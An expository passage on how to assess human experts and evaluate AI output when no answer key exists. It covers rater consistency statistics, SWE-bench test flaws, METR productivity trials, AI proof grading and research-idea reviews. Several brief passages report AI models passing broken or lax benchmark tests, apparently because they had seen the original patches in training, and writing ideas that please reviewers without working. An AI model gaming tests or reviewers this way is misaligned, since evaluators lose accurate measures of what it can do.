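Rater C scores by length alone without realizing it. The second answer is the longest, at 900 words, and the first is the shortest, at 150. He distinguishes clearly between the answers and hardly ever changes his mind, so his CWS is nearly as high as A's. But A thinks the first answer is much better than the second, and C thinks the opposite. If there is a single right ranking, at least one of them is wrong, and CWS doesn't show which. As Weiss and Shanteau themselves say, a high CWS is necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

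Testers can catch someone like Rater C if they suspect which irrelevant cue he is responding to. They could pad one of the answers with sentences that add nothing and show him both versions on different days. A good rater should score the padded version the same or slightly lower. This works only for the cues that testers think of, so it is better to ask people who know the field which cues would mislead a careless judge.

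### How closely the index follows accuracy

One way to find out whether the CWS index measures anything useful is to try it on tasks that have right answers. In 2009, Weiss and four other researchers ranked people on such tasks by accuracy and by CWS, then compared the two rankings.

In the first experiment, 20 college students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for three to five seconds, too short for most people to work it out properly, and the students then had to enter an answer within 30 seconds. They did 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, first adding and then multiplying, and each problem came up twice. The rank correlation between CWS and average error was −0.46, or −0.50 without one student whose CWS was far higher than anyone else's. The correlation is negative because a better judge has a higher CWS and a smaller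 error.

In the second experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted toward a mark on a flat mat from nine starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 meters away. The researchers calculated CWS from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the mark or the direction of the putt. CWS still had a rank correlation of −0.68 with average error. Golfers who hit the ball farther when the target is farther away, and about equally far each time from the same place, usually leave it near the target.

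The researchers also tried consensus, or how close each person's responses were to the group's average. It tracked accuracy more closely than CWS did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the golfers and 0.70 for the students. These samples are too small for precise comparisons. With 12 golfers, a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.9.

A more serious reason not to rely on these results when testing people who rate essays or AI answers is that everyone in both experiments understood the goal. Every golfer could see the mark and was trying to reach it, and every student knew what addition was. Nobody was like Rater C, who carefully judges the wrong thing. The experiments show that CWS can rank people who agree on the goal, but not how it performs when some people have misunderstood it, which is the main worry in fields with no answer key.

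Other evidence has a similar weakness. In *People who judge people*, Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006) asked occupational therapy students to decide which clients should get priority, before and after specific training. The students' CWS scores rose considerably, and their scores before training correlated with their course grades. But training would also raise CWS if it taught everyone to apply the same mistaken rule. The grades are somewhat better evidence because they come from outside the test, but the teachers who gave them may follow the same mistaken rule.

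Mellers and colleagues tested whether people known to be accurate are also consistent. They gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal", and asked what probability each phrase expressed. A consistent person gives "likely" about the same number whatever the event. The superforecasters matched or outperformed the other groups, both on consistency and on telling strong phrases from weak ones. This supports the idea that accurate judges tend to have these two qualities, but it does not support the claim that people with these qualities are accurate.

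### Measuring agreement between experts

When testers have neither an answer key nor repeated cases, they often ask several experts to judge the same cases and measure how often the experts agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 AI answers and give the same verdict on 84. That is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce, because two people who each approved 90 percent at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

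Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these reviewers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had approved half of the answers and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the reviewers, so comparing two teams by their kappas is unfair if one saw mostly good answers.

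For scores on a scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between the judges or random error. Its strict form treats a difference in harshness as disagreement, while an ordinary correlation is unaffected by it. If one reviewer gives four answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the strict intraclass correlation is only 0.25. A company that only wants to pick the best answer can ignore this difference in harshness, but a company that rejects every answer scoring below 6 has to account for it.

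The intraclass correlation can also compare one judge's repeated scores of the same cases, and it then contains the same information as the CWS index. When the judge scores each case twice, the correlation equals (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1), which is 0.96 for Rater A and 0.95 for Rater C. Rater B's is slightly below 0, so the test found no consistency in those scores.

### Whether experts should agree

Researchers disagree about what these figures prove. Many share Einhorn's view that experts should agree. *Why Do Experts Disagree?* (Shanteau, 2000) calls this the "Experts-Should-Converge" hypothesis. On this view, experts who differ must be incompetent or biased. Shanteau thinks disagreement is natural, because experts work on problems that are complex, badly defined and still changing. He and Weiss also object that people can agree on wrong answers.

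The best formal case for using agreement to test expertise comes from anthropology. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model for ethnographers who don't know the answers to their own questions or how much each informant knows. The model estimates both at once. In its simplest version, people answer true-or-false questions, and each person either knows the answer or guesses at random. Two people then agree more than half the time only because they both know some of the answers.

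Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86 percent of the questions, Ann and Cara on 72.5 percent, and Ben and Cara on 70 percent. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 removes the lucky matches and leaves 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Each result is the share of answers one person knows multiplied by the share the other knows. Ann's share is therefore √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.8 and Cara's 0.5. A researcher without an answer key can therefore tell that Ann knows the most, and can give her answers the most weight in constructing the key.

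This method assumes that only knowledge makes people agree more often than chance. If Ann and Ben both prefer long answers, their shared preference will raise the estimate of how much they know. The assumption causes less trouble in ethnography, where researchers ask what members of a culture believe, so a widely shared answer is almost by definition right. It causes more trouble in law, where a court can reject an argument that every lawyer in the firm likes.

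Agreement also fails as a test when most of the group is wrong. Two reviewers who err independently on yes-or-no questions will agree 58 percent of the time if each is right 70 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and also if each is right only 30 percent of the time. The majority of five independent reviewers is right about 84 percent of the time if each is right 70 percent of the time, but only about 32 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time. In a group like the last one, the person who most often votes with the others is likely to be one of the least accurate.

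When a group is competent, agreement can be a very useful sign of accuracy. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose yes-or-no decisions were most similar to other people's also tended to be the most accurate. This held for breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. Consensus probably did so well in the putting experiment because experienced golfers hit the ball about the right distance on average.

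An average can be badly wrong even when several members of the group are good. The 48 experts who estimated the number of contaminated beef samples gave middle figures that averaged 533, when the answer was 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme estimates are common enough in many fields to keep averages from stabilizing as more experts are added. Someone who judges experts by their distance from the group's average may therefore be comparing them with a few people's enormous errors. It is safer to compare them with the median, the middle estimate when all are put in order.

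Asking experts to rate one another does not avoid these problems. *Expert Status and Performance* collected ratings at a series of workshops and found that people's ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from their peers. That could be because they all knew who was good or because they all relied on the same reputations, so peer ratings need checking against seeded cases too.

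Agreement with a group is therefore about as good a sign of skill as the group's own record on cases with known answers. If the law firm's partners have done well on the 50 old disputes, a new colleague who usually agrees with them is probably good too. But if nobody has tested the partners, her agreement shows only that she judges cases as they do.

Disagreement is often more useful, because the firm can look into it. It could ask two lawyers who scored a memo differently to identify the step on which they disagree. If one has seen that the contract requires notice by post, the other may read the clause and change her mind. But if one wants short memos and the other wants thorough ones, neither has made a mistake, and the firm has to decide which kind it wants before it can test anyone's judgment of memos.

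## Judging AI output that can be checked: code, mathematics and factual claims

Some questions about AI output have a right answer that people can find. They can run a program or follow a proof line by line, and they may be able to settle a factual claim by looking it up. Such work usually meets the first condition for skilled intuition, because it contains signs of whether it is right. It can also meet the second, because a programmer who makes a mistake may see an error message within seconds.

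Experts learn to judge only the properties they have seen tested. A programmer who has fixed ten thousand bugs has learned a lot about what makes code fail, but may never have found out how long the work would have taken with a different tool.

| Judgment | Where the cues are | How the expert finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what was asked | In the code | She runs it, often within minutes |
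| The code will be easy to maintain | Partly in the code | Over months or years, as people change it |
| AI saved time on the task | Half of them are missing | Almost never, because nobody does the same task twice |
| The proof is valid | In the proof | A computer checks it, or other readers do |
| The result is new | In other people's papers | Only if someone finds an earlier proof |

### Patches that pass the tests

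Programmers usually judge a patch, a change to an existing program, by running automated tests on it and having an experienced person read it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of AI coding ability, uses only the tests. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI system gets a description and the code from before the repair. Without seeing the tests, it has to write a patch that passes all of them, including some that check whether the rest of the program still works.

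METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of those.

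METR therefore treated a 68 percent approval rate as a perfect score, so a model received an adjusted score of 50 percent if the maintainers approved 34 percent of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in the study, passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that task length fell to about 8 minutes when success was based on the maintainers' decisions. METR considers both estimates rough, but the difference between them is large.

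Whether the tests or the maintainers are right depends on why a maintainer rejects a patch. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which the tests should have caught. A maintainer who notices such a fault can usually write a new test that the patch fails, so others can check her judgment. Other patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The tests didn't measure these faults, and the maintainers are better judges of them because they have to keep working with the code.

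The maintainers' judgments are still not very reliable, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. This is close to showing an expert the same case twice, although a different maintainer may have made the original decision. With only 47 patches, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 82 percent, and METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average, so their objections seem to have been mostly minor. A rejection that identifies a bug should therefore count for much more than one about style.

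The comparison also put the AI systems at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Newer models may do better.

### When the tests are wrong

Sometimes the maintainer would be right to approve a patch that fails the benchmark's tests. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138.

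In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that the description did not. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a programmer who chose any other name could solve the problem and still fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362.

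METR's maintainers found fewer unfair tests than OpenAI's engineers did. They looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be almost 20 percent, and METR did not choose the patches at random. OpenAI's engineers also asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular patch was good enough to accept. METR's count could therefore miss an unfair test if the patch that failed it was also bad.

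The engineers who screened the problems in 2024 probably missed these faults because they lacked feedback. A test that demands a particular function name looks reasonable next to the original patch, which uses that name. The fault becomes obvious only when someone solves the problem another way. By 2026, the auditors could look for faults in the problems that a strong model repeatedly failed.

Auditing only the failures cannot reveal tests that let bad patches through. OpenAI's next audit covered both kinds of fault. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it then checked the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. The engineers noticed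 overly lax tests more often, naming them as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had passed 80.3 percent of these tasks. If 30 percent are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Lax tests would explain some of these passes. Where the tests were unfair, the model may have passed because it had already seen the answer. Every leading model that OpenAI tested on the older benchmark could reproduce some of the original patches or specific details of the problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

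When an expert and a test disagree about a patch, someone should ask for specifics. If the expert thinks the code is wrong, she should be able to give an input on which it fails. If the test rejects the code, someone should be able to point to the sentence in the description that the code violates.

### How much time AI saves

A developer who judges code well may still misjudge the tools that write it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, most of which took no more than a few hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 110 tasks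 without AI and 136 with AI allowed, for which they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The last column of the table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
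| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so its size is uncertain. But even the lower end is far from what the developers believed after months of work.

The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, so they would put two tasks in the right order about 70 percent of the time. This is a clear case of fractionated expertise, probably because developers find out how long each task took but never how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa.

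The developer could not easily have noticed the slowdown from experience either. Each developer did about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours, and a 19 percent difference is hard to notice when tasks vary that much. The researchers found the slowdown by adding up and comparing times that the developers themselves had reported, which nobody had done before.

Attribute substitution may also have contributed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person judging whether a tool saved time may instead answer the easier question of whether the work felt easy. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether developers were giving up speed to make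 the work easier.

They also warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the tools date from early 2025. Even those tools may have saved time for someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI reduced the time those ten spent on tasks by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

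METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves him 20 percent of his total time. If he holds back two of those four tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5 percent.

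METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and could not say how much time that task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

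A developer who believed in both years that AI saved him about 20 percent of his time may have been wrong the first year and right the second, even if his judgment had not improved. Once he stops working without AI, he also loses the comparison he needs to correct his estimate.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a time saving of 67 percent. Most thought the value of their work had risen by less, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey cannot establish which group's estimates are more accurate. METR suggests asking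 managers or productivity researchers instead of workers, but they would also need records of comparable work done with and without AI.

### Grading AI proofs

A proof is a fixed text that an expert can check step by step. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well experts do this. Its 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. They marked 5,062 AI proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect, and rated 43 percent correct.

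Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4 percent of these. If each judge errs independently at a rate p, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 0.05, an error in one proof out of 20. Since 43 percent of the proofs were correct, two judges would agree about 51 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.80.

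The true error rate may be higher than 5 percent, because the equation assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. The coordinator found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. Some errors are probably so subtle that both judges miss them and agree on the wrong verdict. A student who is stuck may admit it, which helps the grader, but only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect AI solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem.

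Checking only the final answer can miss an invalid proof. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct final answers about equally often on one set of problems. When judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent.

AI systems can grade such proofs about as well as these experts. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts 89.3 percent of the time, close to the 90.4 percent agreement between two people. But some of those human verdicts are wrong. If 5 percent are, and GPT-5's errors are unrelated to them, GPT-5 is wrong about 6 percent of the time.

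Graders agree less when they have to give partial credit or when the mathematics is more advanced. *GTBench* (2026) had experts grade AI answers in graph theory, including graduate-level proofs. Two of the experts reached a kappa of 0.77 on one set of answers but only 0.48 on another, which came from models prompted to reason step by step. *GTBench* attributes the low figures partly to graders disagreeing about when a flawed proof deserves some credit. An organization that needs reliable grades could therefore have graders decide first whether a proof is valid, and then how much credit a flawed one deserves.

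High correlations between average grades can also hide mistakes about individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. Their average grades for each model correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But each model produced 60 solutions, so a grader that was too harsh on one and too lenient on another could still get the average right. The paper said the automatic grader might notice details that people miss, but recommended using it alongside human checking when the grade of a single proof matters.

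### The 722 manuscripts

Competition problems have known solutions, which the judges of the Open Proof Corpus could often consult, but judges of research mathematics have no such solutions to check against. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) says that it is hard to establish that research-level proofs are correct without expert review. OpenAI later produced far more proofs than experts could quickly review.

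On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof; human readers still have to check the rest.

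OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the mistakes, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

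By then, people had found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. The actual error rate may be higher, because errors can go unnoticed in manuscripts that nobody has read carefully, just as an auditor can miss a fraud. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

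An earlier release left less for readers to check. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. All ten came with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that these contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved. Readers could still question the results, but they didn't need to search the proofs for mistakes such as sign errors.

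Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose a theorem should cover all even numbers, but the person or AI system translating it accidentally writes a condition no number can meet, such as being both even and odd. Any claim about such numbers is trivially true, so Lean will accept the proof. An expert still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it is closer to what experts do every day.

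Experts' first impressions of the manuscripts are harder to interpret. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on one of his favorite problems. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee.

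Both reactions are reasonable judgments of the writing, but writing quality may no longer be a reliable sign of whether a proof is valid. When a stranger emails a mathematician a badly written proof of a famous conjecture, it is almost always wrong, and mathematicians have had plenty of practice recognizing such proofs. But an AI system can explain a correct proof badly or make a mistake in smooth prose. Until someone compares experts' first impressions with checked results, an expert's feeling that an AI-written manuscript is junk is weak evidence that the proof is wrong.

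### Claims of fact and answer keys

A valid proof may still come with a false claim that it is new. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The problems were listed as "open" on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who uses the word to mean that he personally doesn't know of a solution.

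Weil and the colleagues who repeated his claim seem to have answered the easier question of whether the website called the problem open, instead of the harder one of whether anyone had solved it. Knowing mathematics does not help much with the harder question, because the cues are in other people's papers and not in the proof. The feedback is also one-sided, since one earlier paper shows that a result is not new, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper that uses different terms. An expert who says "I have never seen this before" deserves trust only to the extent that she has searched, and she should say where she looked.

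Experts also make factual claims when they write the answer key for a test, and a key can contain mistakes even after careful review. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on true-or-false questions about AI answers, and 10 percent of the key is wrong. A reviewer who is always right will score 90 percent. If reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the key's, one who is right 95 percent of the time will score about 86 percent, and one who is right 80 percent of the time will score 74 percent. The test still ranks the reviewers correctly, but the gap between the last two shrinks from 15 points to 12. The only way to score 100 percent is to repeat the key's mistakes, as a model might if it had seen the key in training.

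The company can find many of these mistakes by rechecking the questions on which its best reviewers contradict the key. It should also check the original sources for a random sample of the questions on which everyone agrees with the key, because the reviewers may have learned the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

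## Judging AI research ideas and papers before the results are in

Unlike a mathematical proof, which is right or wrong as soon as it is written, a proposed experiment has no result until someone spends weeks or months running it, and most are never run. Reviewers therefore seldom learn whether their judgments were right, and when they do, it is mostly for proposals they liked. AI systems have made this problem more pressing because they can write thousands of proposals in the time a person takes to write one.

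### A blind comparison of ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI and human ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea on one of seven topics, such as making language models more factual. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. One set contained the 49 AI ideas that the system ranked highest, and a second contained 49 that a researcher picked from its output. Seventeen ideas were in both sets. A language model then rewrote every human and AI idea in the same style so that reviewers would not judge the ideas by their prose.

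Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty, the system's own picks 5.64 and the researcher's picks 5.81. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the difference could have been chance.

The study compared selected AI ideas with human ideas that were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their ideas on the spot, and on average the writers rated their ideas in about the top 43 percent of their own past work. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest.

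The reviewers also agreed very little with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66 percent for finished papers at NeurIPS 2021 and about 72 percent for papers at ICLR 2024, both leading AI conferences.

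Reviewers' overall scores for an idea had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting they found it and 0.73 with how novel they found it, but only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether it came from a person or the AI system. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

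The table shows the average scores for the 43 ideas before and after the experiments. The last two columns show how well an idea's first score predicted its second.

| | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
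| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ideas. AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They lost their lead and ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 ideas these final gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

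The correlations matter more to anyone who has to choose between proposals. By the conversion used earlier for the estate agent's houses, a correlation of 0.16 means that ranking two human ideas by the first reviewers' overall scores would give the right order about 55 percent of the time. For two AI ideas, it would do so 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

These figures are rough. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. Disagreement between reviewers also makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If the first scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the second 0.6, even a perfect correlation between an idea's promise and its success would be measured as only 0.42 (√(0.3 × 0.6)). So a proposal may well contain cues to its success, but a few reviewers' scores are a very poor way to find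 them.

### Was it a fair test?

The AI ideas might have done worse because people carried them out badly. Si and colleagues guarded against this by allowing changes to the details of an experiment but not to the method it was testing. The people carrying out the ideas made about three changes per idea for both human and AI ideas. Reviewers rated the papers' faithfulness to the original idea at 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

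The executors replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas, to save time and money. One of these six had excited its first reviewers partly because of its planned study with native speakers of several languages. When the researchers left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

Other differences are harder to rule out. People with AI ideas spent 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish. All but one of them gave personal reasons, but it is easier to decide you are too busy to finish when the idea is weak.

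Chance probably explains some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before the experiments, while the two full sets of 49 had averaged 5.48 and 5.57. If the extra half point came from generous reviewers, new reviewers would tend to score the ideas about that much lower. That would still leave well over a point of the 1.88-point fall unexplained.

A more basic objection is that the later scores are expert judgments too, so the study may show only that two panels disagreed. This is a fair criticism of the novelty scores, because the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty even though an experiment cannot make an idea less original. Perhaps the second panel found more earlier work, or perhaps disappointing results made the ideas seem less original. The objection is weaker for effectiveness, because the second panel could read the results. Reviewers rated whether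 the method had done better than established ones, on a scale where 3 meant mostly on par with them and 8 meant strong, consistent improvement. They might differ by a point on that scale, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a method worked at all.

The first panel had to guess whether the ideas would work, and some members avoided the question. One said an AI idea would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". This looks like attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. "Would this be exciting if it worked?" is much easier to answer than "Will it work?", and an AI system that has read thousands of abstracts can write ideas that do well on the easier question.

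The rule against changing the method also makes the study unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. Researchers free to make such revisions might have rescued some of the AI ideas and some of the human ones. Li and Chen also report a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas, each containing a version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. The judge may have been right about some of those rewrites, but the text alone clearly did not reveal which version had been tested.

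### Predicting which idea will win

A firmer test uses measured results instead of the second panel. In BrainBench, an early example from neuroscience, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues used language models to change the findings in published abstracts, then asked human experts and language models which version was the original. Their 2025 paper reported that the language models did better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues consider this task too easy, since even a small model with extra training got over 80 percent right. A reader may also spot an altered abstract because the change fits badly with the rest of the text, without having foreseen the result.

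Wen and colleagues instead described two methods for the same problem, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safeguards, without giving the results, and asked which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing each judged the pairs on one topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Five of them judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent).

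The best researcher on each topic did better, and together these five were right 60 percent of the time. But this isn't evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69 percent right on average.

The experts' agreement is equally unimpressive. Individuals matched the majority vote 75.1 percent of the time, but each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each match their group's majority 69 percent of the time.

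A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, and able to look up older papers, got 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs right. That is only seven more pairs than the experts got right. Wen and colleagues call these pairs a challenging subset, so neither score shows how people or the system would do on an ordinary selection. The system got 77 percent right on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence that descriptions of methods contain cues to their success.

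This evidence is not conclusive, because a language model wrote the descriptions from published papers and may have included hints about which idea won. Wen and colleagues checked for some shortcuts of this kind. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it, and the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested it on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si's group. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

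Models without the extra training seemed to do no better than chance, but the scoring was strict. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule, so GPT-4.1's 52 percent may reflect some ability.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small, cheap models on results from public leaderboards, and they matched or beat leading models at picking the better idea. The paper does not show how much these models would help a researcher choose what to work on.

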